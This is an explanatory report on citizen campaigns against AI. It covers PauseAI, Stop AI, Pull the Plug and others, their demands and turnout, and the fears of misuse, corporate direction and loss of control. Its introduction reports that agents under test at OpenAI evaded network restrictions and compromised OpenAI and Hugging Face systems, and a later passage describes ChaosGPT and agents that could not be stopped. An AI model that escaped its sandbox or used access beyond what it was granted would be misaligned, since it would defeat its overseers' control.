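# What citizen campaigners fear from AI: misuse, misdirection and loss of control

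## Who the campaigners are and what they ask for

Organised campaigners have protested against artificial intelligence (AI) in the streets since 2023. They march past company offices, sign petitions, write to lawmakers and occasionally go on hunger strike. Most claim no professional expertise in AI, so this report calls them "citizen campaigners", though some engineers and researchers also take part. They want governments to slow AI, ban some of it or bring it under public control. Their reasons vary widely, from worry about losing a bookkeeping job to worry about human extinction.

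Most of what the campaigners say expresses one of three fears. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and rings her father to ask for money. Misdirection is the complaint that people nobody chose are steering AI towards the wrong ends. For example, a company might take farmland for a data centre and train models there that will replace some of the neighbours at work. Even if this is legal and the models work as intended, nobody has asked the neighbours. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might copy themselves onto outside computers, and its engineers might fail to shut them down. In a milder case in July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI got round network restrictions and compromised parts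 of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak listed this among the incidents that preceded a London march in November.

Experts commonly separate harm by users from harm by the system itself. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it was unacceptable to deploy models "that can be used against us or that could evade human control", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The distinction depends on who intends the harm, since both can involve the same kind of damage. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, counts new viruses and cyberattacks among the ways AI itself might turn on people, and a terrorist with a good enough model could attempt both.

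Misdirection has no such clear counterpart. In October 2026, more than 20 people, including Bengio and Hinton, wrote a paper on what might follow if AI took over AI research. According to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), they fear biological and cyber threats that outpace defences, people losing control of the systems, and states turning a modest lead into a decisive one. Only the worry about unequal power is close to the campaigners' complaint, which also covers what AI is for. This report uses "misdirection" for convenience, as campaigners seldom use the word and usually ask who decides.

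### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He took the idea of a pause from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published that March. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. By October 2026 PauseAI was a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian article reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

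PauseAI does not allow illegal protest, so Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to use civil disobedience, broke away and founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter had come from climate and abortion-rights protest, and had once spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington. In February 2025 police arrested him and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that September he went without food for 30 days outside the AI company Anthropic, as Morgan recounts in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices over threats from a person with links to Stop AI. Stop AI denounced the man and said it had alerted the authorities and the companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had never worked with Stop AI. The newsletter Transformer describes these disputes in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

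ControlAI, which also dates from 2023, grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up. Rather than march, its staff lobby lawmakers and buy advertising (they once flew a blimp over an AI summit). As professional advocates, they fit the word "citizen" less well than the others, but many campaigners repeat their central demand, a ban on superintelligence.

The newer groups draw more on climate protest. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. It has about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. It favours direct action, and in October 2026 its members burst into a London hotel dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in the United States in January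 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director in August. The group trains volunteers in states that vote early in presidential primaries, to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started Stop the AI Race after joining the 2025 hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London.

### A pause, a ban, rules, or a vote

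PauseAI wants developers to stop training more capable frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, until they can prove them safe and keep them under democratic control. Existing systems would stay in use. Trazzi wants much the same, with an international agreement that also covers China. In the meantime, researchers would work on narrower applications and on alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its designers intend.

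A ban has a narrower target than a pause and no expiry date. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and to leave the rest of AI development alone. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". ControlAI's ban would let a company train a stronger general model next year as long as it fell short of superintelligence, which PauseAI's pause would not allow. Much therefore depends on who decides how close to superintelligence is too close. Stop AI grew out of the hashtag "No AGI", which sets the limit lower, at artificial general intelligence, or roughly human level.

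Regulation lets AI development continue under rules. It is the vaguest of the demands and probably the easiest to agree on, which may be why it appears on so many banners. In December 2026, Pull the Plug's spokesperson Ioan Marc Jones asked for "people-led regulation" instead of rules shaped by technology companies, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

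Pull the Plug's more distinctive demand is for citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, hear evidence and then recommend or decide policy. The group wants the British government to fund the assemblies and treat their decisions as binding. The demand is about who decides, and an assembly could vote to build AI faster. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* points out that climate campaigners have asked for assemblies before, with little success.

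These categories overlap in practice. Organisers of a US walkout in October 2026, for example, called for a "freeze", in effect a pause to give the public and Congress time to write rules.

### How big the protests are

In its first two years, PauseAI spread to more places but did not draw many more people. Its members protested outside the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and outside OpenAI in San Francisco in February 2024, and in May 2024 they held protests in thirteen countries. PauseAI says its June 2025 demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office was its biggest up to then. Transformer puts the turnout at a few dozen, so the earlier protests must have been smaller.

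Turnout jumped on a Saturday in late February 2026, when PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. About 300 people were there at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion groups afterwards. In July Trazzi led over 200 people past the AI companies' offices in San Francisco, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which cites the San Francisco Chronicle.

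News events then drew in many of the new volunteers. After the Hugging Face break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the September week when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

On 20 October the new American group Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, held its walkout in 50 cities and campuses. The number of sites is a poor guide to turnout, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

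Reports differ on how many people joined PauseAI's London march on 21 November. Yeni Şafak wrote of "hundreds". ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) both give roughly 1,000, and Mills adds that PauseAI called it its largest rally to date. Both articles mention the figure in passing, two weeks later, in a story about a different march. Neither identifies who counted, and the number may well be the organisers' own. PauseAI's British branch reckons that attendance doubles about every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would become a little over 700 by late November, which would fit either report. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of several hundred, possibly 1,000.

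Pull the Plug's March Against the Machines followed on 5 December, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. For this march, the reports agree on a turnout of "hundreds". According to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), more than 30 organisations took part, including Amnesty International UK, and the organisers called it one of the largest protests against AI so far. Even if that is true, the movement is small compared with other causes that have drawn far larger crowds in London. A few protesters have taken more severe action. On 2 December Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic, as Pho reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026).

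### Petitions

Far more people sign statements than join marches. The best-known text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public gives it "strong" backing. This is between a pause and a ban, because the prohibition has conditions for ending but no end date. The early signatories included Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the singer Kate Bush and, from opposite ends of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

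The number of signatures is uncertain. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 in the autumn of 2025. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. But the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters had shown 134,015 in June, apparently for the same statement. For now, 71,390 is the safer figure because it comes from the page where people sign.

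In March 2026, trade unions, Christian leaders and parents' groups joined PauseAI and ControlAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. That autumn, video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them launched Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

### How ordinary the citizens are

PauseAI describes its supporters as scientists, parents, students, workers and community leaders. Reporters have met people from most of these groups. Those they met in London in February included a musician and three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". The Pull the Plug members at the October hotel dinner included Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before. Students made up much of the American walkout,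 and 19 of the 22 sites on an early list in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* are universities.

The best sign that the February march reached people outside the AI world is that the marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute had dominated that week's headlines, and he had expected to hear about it in every conversation.

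The description fits the leaders less well. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, is a deep-learning engineer, and Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, is an AI safety researcher. Others, like Lurken, Warnow and Reichstadter, are experienced activists from other causes. Pull The Plug's *About Us* credits its founding to "a small group of ordinary people", which is fair in terms of AI expertise, but the group also has a fundraiser, a content lead and the anonymous backer from the industry. The distinction is hard to draw even among the marchers. Aleesa Carbo, who marched in San Francisco in July, is both a student and an AI researcher.

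### Where evidence of their views comes from

Interviews give the fullest account of why people march, but reporters speak to only a few marchers, and the concerns they hear depend heavily on who organised the march. Yeni Şafak quoted three people at PauseAI's march on 21 November, and all three spoke of human extinction. Two weeks later, ETV Bharat quoted two people at Pull the Plug's march. One spoke about corporate power, and the other, a bookkeeper called Jacqueline, about lost jobs, lost farmland and wealth "concentrated at the top". Either report alone would give a lopsided picture of the movement.

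Placards come from more people, but each holds about six words, which are not always the carrier's own. "It's not too late to regulate" appeared in San Francisco in July and again in London in December. Open letters and petitions have many signers, but somebody else wrote the text. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence lists concerns from economic obsolescence to extinction, and readers cannot tell from a signature which of these moved the signer. Letters to lawmakers have the same limitation when a group supplies the wording.

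The groups' platforms are the most careful statements available, but also the most strategic. PauseAI's British branch, for example, regards job losses and autonomous weapons as serious in themselves and also as a way to lead people towards concern about extinction. A platform is good evidence of what organisers want their supporters to care about, but weaker evidence of why those supporters joined.

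## The fear that people will use AI to do harm

Campaigns against particular uses of AI are older than PauseAI, and established rights organisations run many of them. Their supporters do not have to believe that AI will ever act against its makers' wishes. They worry that a bully, police force or army will gain a new ability or be able to use an old one more easily. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) gives the extreme example of a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone carrying a poster or everyone who speaks a certain language. Those drones would be working as intended, and the danger would come from whoever gave the order, so the obvious remedy is to forbid such orders.

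### Weapons and military targeting

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets from sensor data without a human decision. Before a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), the three groups' statement, lists unlawful killings among the dangers, along with the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for them. WGCU reported that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that a machine can recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the laws of war protect.

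The campaigners did not get their mandate. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention behind the talks has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Russia led the resistance this time, and the United States was also reluctant.

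Many governments support the campaign, but it is hard to say how many. Stop Killer Robots counts 130, as Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). The group's count halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was lower, perhaps because some supporters had yet to speak. Reports also disagree about France and Germany. WGCU said they called for a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian, said they opposed any such law.

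Campaigners have got round a deadlock like this before, when governments negotiated the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN's consensus process. A treaty might be worth having even without the main military powers. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile.

A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would miss much of what armies already do with AI, because people can approve AI-assisted strikes one by one. Antena 3 reported that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. Some opposition to military AI has come from inside the industry. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company gave up the contract. Waging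 Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* presents this as an example of what organised dissent can do, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Google staff also organised against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but Google kept it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or run AI systems, and found that success was often partial or reversible.

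### Facial recognition

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom a facial recognition system had wrongly matched to a theft suspect. San Francisco had already banned the technology in May 2019, although Waging Nonviolence credits the activists who rallied around Williams's case with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban it. The American Civil Liberties Union took up his case and wanted Detroit's police to stop using facial recognition in investigations. Under a 2024 settlement the police kept the technology but agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

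San Francisco's ban applies to the city's own departments, not to the companies that sell the technology. Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs collected from the web, has not paid fines imposed under European data protection law. Pi and colleagues note that it has no offices or assets in the EU for regulators to go after.

The Williams case is an awkward example of misuse. The officers used a legal tool for its intended purpose, and it gave a wrong result. Campaigners still reasonably blame the police, because the police decided how much to trust the tool.

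### Sexual deepfakes

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, had launched a "spicy" mode the previous August. On 14 January the American women's group UltraViolet and its allies published letters asking Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. They accused the two companies of profiting from the abuse, according to UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026).

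Estimates of the scale vary widely. UltraViolet cited the analysis firm Copyleaks, which found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute posted to X. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample to about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. The two groups did not count quite the same thing, but even the lower figure means over 1,400 images a day.

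Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Britain promised on 12 January to ban "nudification" apps and make it an offence to create such images, as RUSI's *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls* describes. X announced restrictions the same month, but the British domestic abuse charity Refuge still wanted regulation, arguing that "when tech companies are left to police themselves, women and girls pay the price".

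An EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. It carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That day the European Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores what they were doing about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This was close to what UltraViolet had demanded 11 months earlier. The campaign can take only part of the credit, because the European Parliament had called for action on these apps in November 2025, before the Grok scandal.

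The EU ban on AI nudification tools may be difficult to enforce. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The market is also large. Research cited by 444 found 181 nudification sites that together averaged over 40 million unique visitors a month.

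### Scams, disinformation and cyberattacks

Campaigning against a harm is harder when nobody can identify who caused it. Pi and colleagues found that the outcome of a challenge depended partly on how tangible the harm was and whether people could trace it to someone. UltraViolet could write to Apple, but the father who wires money to a scammer using a cloned voice usually doesn't know whom to blame. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), victims of AI fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment. The report cites a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

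Disinformation worries people who have never joined a campaign. In June 2023 a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,000 Americans to rank statements about making AI safe, with OpenAI as a "committed audience". Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) found that participants ranked misuse, including misinformation and hate speech, highest among specific kinds of risk, though they ranked good oversight higher still. The non-profit asked AI companies to show that they enforce their own rules on acceptable use, and six participants put their concerns to OpenAI at a roundtable. This was a consultation that involved OpenAI from the start, and its requests were much more modest than the marchers' demands.

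The Hugging Face break-in, the cyberattack that helped PauseAI's recruitment, had no criminal behind it, so it is a poor example of misuse.

### What experts mean by malicious use

Bengio and colleagues divide malicious use into criminal content such as scams and deepfakes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They give manipulation about as much space as cyberattacks or weapons. Experts' heavier emphasis on hacking and pathogens is clearer in what they want to prevent outright. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists cyberattacks and help with producing weapons among the proposed "red lines" for AI.

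There is now strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI to find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving people to make the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but their evidence stops in December 2025, months before the Hugging Face break-in. They also could not say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, since both want to find the same flaws.

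For biology the evidence is less direct. In one study OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The study tested knowledge, but someone who wants to make a weapon also needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. "Uplift" studies address this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early ones found little or no benefit from AI, but a later one found a substantial benefit on stand-in tasks when the model had no safeguards. In 2025 several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that an adversary could use superintelligence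 to "design a bioweapon".

The reasoning behind the concern has changed little since *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs. Its chapter on malicious use opens with the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Few people want to do something like that, and fewer know how. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and access to create a new pathogen. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises in proportion to that number, and that AI assistants could multiply it many times. One success would be enough, because a virus spreads by itself. The claim about AI assistants is the weakest part of the argument, because if lab work is the real obstacle, a chatbot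 that explains the theory adds far fewer capable people than the argument assumes.

### Different culprits, different remedies

Campaigners blame states and companies about as often as criminals. They object to armies that automate strikes, police forces that trust false facial recognition matches, and platforms that sell undressing tools. Bengio and colleagues write mostly about criminals, terrorists and state-linked hackers. Their 2026 edition has no section on autonomous weapons or police surveillance, because they narrowed it to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and left subjects such as privacy to others. Hendrycks and colleagues do cover autonomous weapons, but as part of the AI race. They argue that a general may adopt such weapons without malice, for fear that the enemy will do so first. A Stop Killer Robots campaigner could accept that argument and still want to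 stop the general.

Campaigners mostly point to people who have already been hurt. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Experts who worry about pathogens, by contrast, are thinking of an event that has not happened and could kill millions. A policymaker can rank the two harms only by guessing how likely that event is, which nobody knows.

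These differences explain much of the disagreement about remedies. A ban on a use suits an identifiable offender with something to lose, such as an army or an app store. It does little against a terrorist, since biological weapons are already illegal. Experts therefore want to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed identity checks on customers, access only through the developer's own servers, and legal liability for developers. Bengio and colleagues describe filters that refuse dangerous requests and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures also hinder honest users, because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask the same question. They are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately and the developer can never recall.

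Some proposals combine the approaches. The EU's nudification ban lets providers sell an image generator if it has adequate safeguards against this use, as Kitson explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). At the London march in February, a musician called Andy suggested to Transformer's reporter that a licensing scheme should permit only legitimate uses of AI. That would be far stricter than the EU law.

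Restricting the model has a drawback that campaigners are well placed to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and companies, and warn that measures against the first can make the second more likely. A government that watches everyone closely enough to catch the next Aum Shinrikyo can also catch dissidents. If only a few trusted companies may hold the strongest models, those companies become very powerful. People who already distrust Google and the police are unlikely to campaign for such measures.

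That may be part of why campaigners say so little about pathogens. In Transformer's account of the February march, people talked about data centres, water and the theft of artists' work, but not biological weapons. One march is thin evidence, but there are other reasons to expect the same elsewhere. Nobody is known to have died of an AI-designed virus, so campaigners have no victim like Robert Williams to point to, whereas risk experts are used to planning for disasters that have had no victims yet. The best evidence comes from specialist tests, and researchers sometimes withhold the results because publishing them could help an attacker. There is also no obvious building to protest outside. And campaigners who already fear extinction don't need to imagine a terrorist, since they expect the AI itself to be dangerous.

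### Is AI only a tool?

If the danger comes from the user, AI might seem no more to blame than a hammer. There are good arguments for this view. The skill that finds a software flaw for an attacker also finds it for the software's owner, and no change to the skill itself could make it help only the owner. The view also places responsibility on someone a court can punish. It is roughly right about the fraudster who uses a cloned voice.

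The argument that blame lies with the user rather than the tool works less well for Grok. Whoever typed the request was at fault, but a company had decided how easy the request would be to fulfil, and had given the product a "spicy" mode. When X announced its restrictions, it was changing the product, while its users presumably wanted much the same things as before. The EU's commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, also focused on the product in December, saying that the law bans the tools that make the abuse possible, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

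The comparison is even weaker when the system acts by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish tools, such as toasters, from agents. Their example of a dangerous agent is ChaosGPT, which somebody built on GPT-4 in 2023 and instructed to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead or hack into anything. Agents have become much better at both since then. If a more capable agent were given such a goal, a person would still be responsible for choosing it, but the agent would choose the steps and the person might be unable to stop it. In that case, misuse would have led to loss of control, and arresting the person would not stop the agent.

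Autonomous weapons raise a smaller version of the same problem, because a commander who launches one does not know exactly what it will do. The Red Cross calls them "unpredictable", unlike a bullet with a known trajectory, according to the Los Angeles Times. Edwards reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit systems whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

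Governments can also legally do harm with AI that is entirely under their control. Detroit's police broke no ban on facial recognition when they arrested Williams. The Pentagon was entitled to hire Google for Project Maven, and some states at the Geneva talks argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Whether such cases count as misuse depends on what one thinks of the war or the policing. The Google employees who opposed Maven objected to what their work was for, which they had no vote on, rather than to any breach of the rules.

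## The fear that a few companies are steering AI without consent

The reporters' union at the Sacramento Bee, a Californian newspaper, is in a dispute with its employer much like the one Google's staff had over Maven. Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, has interviewed many families who lost someone in a traffic crash. McClatchy, which runs the paper, might then feed a family's story to a chatbot and publish five key takeaways, which Lange told Columbia Journalism Review was "revolting". She objects to the company using the stories this way at all, and does not want it to do so in the reporters' name, so more accurate summaries would not resolve her objection.

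Campaigners make the same complaint about the whole industry. Irreplaceable, the group behind the American walkout of October 2026, blames "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" for trying to write humanity's future. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a London marcher complains that there has been no proper public conversation about "what it is for, who it serves, and what it costs". The underlying argument appears in Observer's *Fight for the Future's Lia Holland On A.I. Copyright, Human Art* (2023), where Holland, of the American group Fight for the Future, calls AI "an instrument of power" and argues that whoever holds it can use it for anything the law doesn't forbid. On this view, making AI obedient solves little, because it would still do what its owner wants.

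People's use of AI is weak evidence that they consent to how companies develop it. Somebody who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter has not agreed that OpenAI may train on an illustrator's drawings. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 87% had used at least one AI tool. Only 10% had much trust in companies like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to develop and use AI responsibly. Such wide use does count against any claim that the public wants nothing to do with AI, as does the finding that 63% of respondents thought AI made life simpler.

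### Ten thousand comments

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and received 10,068 comments. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published an analysis of them that April, *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It counted 9,313 comments from individuals. About 95% of those, or some 8,850, dealt with copyright, and many discussed AI's effects on artists. Over 90% of the individuals' comments were very short and hostile, and the institute classed them as "non-substantive".

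The institute used AI to extract recommendations from the comments and group them by topic. It gave no error rate and did not explain how it arrived at the copyright figure. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) did test its method, by comparing how two AI models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, labeled comments by type of sender and outlook on AI. The models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of sender but only about 85% on the outlook. These figures don't measure accuracy, because both models can make the same mistake.

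Carvão and colleagues also told Gemini to discard comments without meaningful policy input. It discarded 485, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". The Institute for Progress had put more than 8,000 in roughly the same category. The two teams had different purposes, but a gap that wide means that the label "non-substantive" depends more on who sorts the comments than on their content. Somebody who writes that AI has no place in America's future wants a policy of not building it.

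The comments cannot be a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, as Carvão and colleagues call them, because the commenters chose themselves. About 40% of the individuals gave no name or an obvious pseudonym, so nobody can tell how many people wrote more than once. When 95% of individuals write about a single subject, the most likely explanation is that word spread among artists and their admirers. The comments are good evidence that these people were angry enough to write to the White House, but we can learn little from them about how much everyone else worries about copyright.

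The Action Plan of July 2025 left out copyright, which commenters had raised, as well as federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses, according to an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It offered data centres faster permits and looser environmental rules, which was more than the organisations that commented had asked for.

### Jobs and children

The picture-book makers at the London march in February 2026 described their grievance much as the commenters did. One told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". Her complaint was both that AI takes work artists have already made and that it leaves no reason for anyone to pay for their next book. A friend of hers worried about a future in which people no longer have to make art at all.

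Outside Meta's office, the marchers shouted "no!" each time they were asked whether they trusted the company to protect their jobs, their data or their children. The questions were about the record of the social media companies. One speaker that day, the academic Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its app store prices, talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. For part of this crowd, AI is the latest product of companies they already distrusted.

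Unions have made the fight over jobs more specific because, unlike marchers, they can ask for a contract clause and stop work until they get it. On 8 April 2026 about 150 staff at the investigative newsroom ProPublica went on strike for 24 hours, after more than two years of negotiating a first contract. Poynter (2026) described the strike as an escalation of the dispute between newsrooms and unions over AI. Students don't yet have an employer to strike against. At the Colorado School of Mines, Genevieve Morrison said in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* that classmates had studied computing for four years and were entering a job market that "kind of doesn't want them".

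The lawsuit that did most to bring parents into the argument was against Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had taken his own life after months of intense conversation with one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed the product to keep children attached to it. Her complaint was therefore about the company's aims, since on her account the product worked as intended. The company disputed the claims.

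Parents' groups have since joined wider coalitions. Parents RISE!, for example, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which demands criminal liability for executives whose products do serious harm, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable has tried to combine all these grievances in one platform. It demands "a say" in how and where AI is used, "a stake" in the resulting economy, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that threaten human existence. The freeze it called for in October would last until the public had all three. Only the slowdown is about loss of control, although Irreplaceable's page advertising the walkout relied heavily on extinction warnings from people inside the AI companies.

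Its 18 partners for the walkout included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Most of them campaign mainly on issues other than AI. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out how the alliance could win legislation. The group would agree a shared agenda in 2027, press every candidate to endorse it in the 2028 elections, and have binding federal rules on the books by 1 January 2030. That is slow compared with the pace of AI development, and a freeze lasting until the rules were in place would run for more than three years.

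The focus of the walkouts varied by location. Students at Florida A&M University talked about AI surveillance of their communities and software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter sees them, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. Marchers in Denver gathered outside Colorado's Public Utilities Commission and asked for a moratorium on data centres.

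Critics doubt that the platform came from the grass roots. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, Irreplaceable discloses no donors, offered organisers $2,000 a week, and employs a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Protos also cites an announcement describing Irreplaceable as having come out of that centre. The nurses' and students' complaints are still real, but these details are awkward for a group whose main charge against the AI companies is that a few people with money are deciding for everyone else.

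### Does a vote against a data centre count?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the limits were narrow. The most common type capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but not the giant ones that serve AI. Others imposed a halt of about 180 days. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans, by 76% and 77%. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

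These measures may not be about the direction of AI. They deal with power, water, land and noise, and a town might vote the same way on a smelter. Someone who uses a chatbot all day can still object to a higher electricity bill, and data centres also carry streaming and social media. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show which one voters had in mind.

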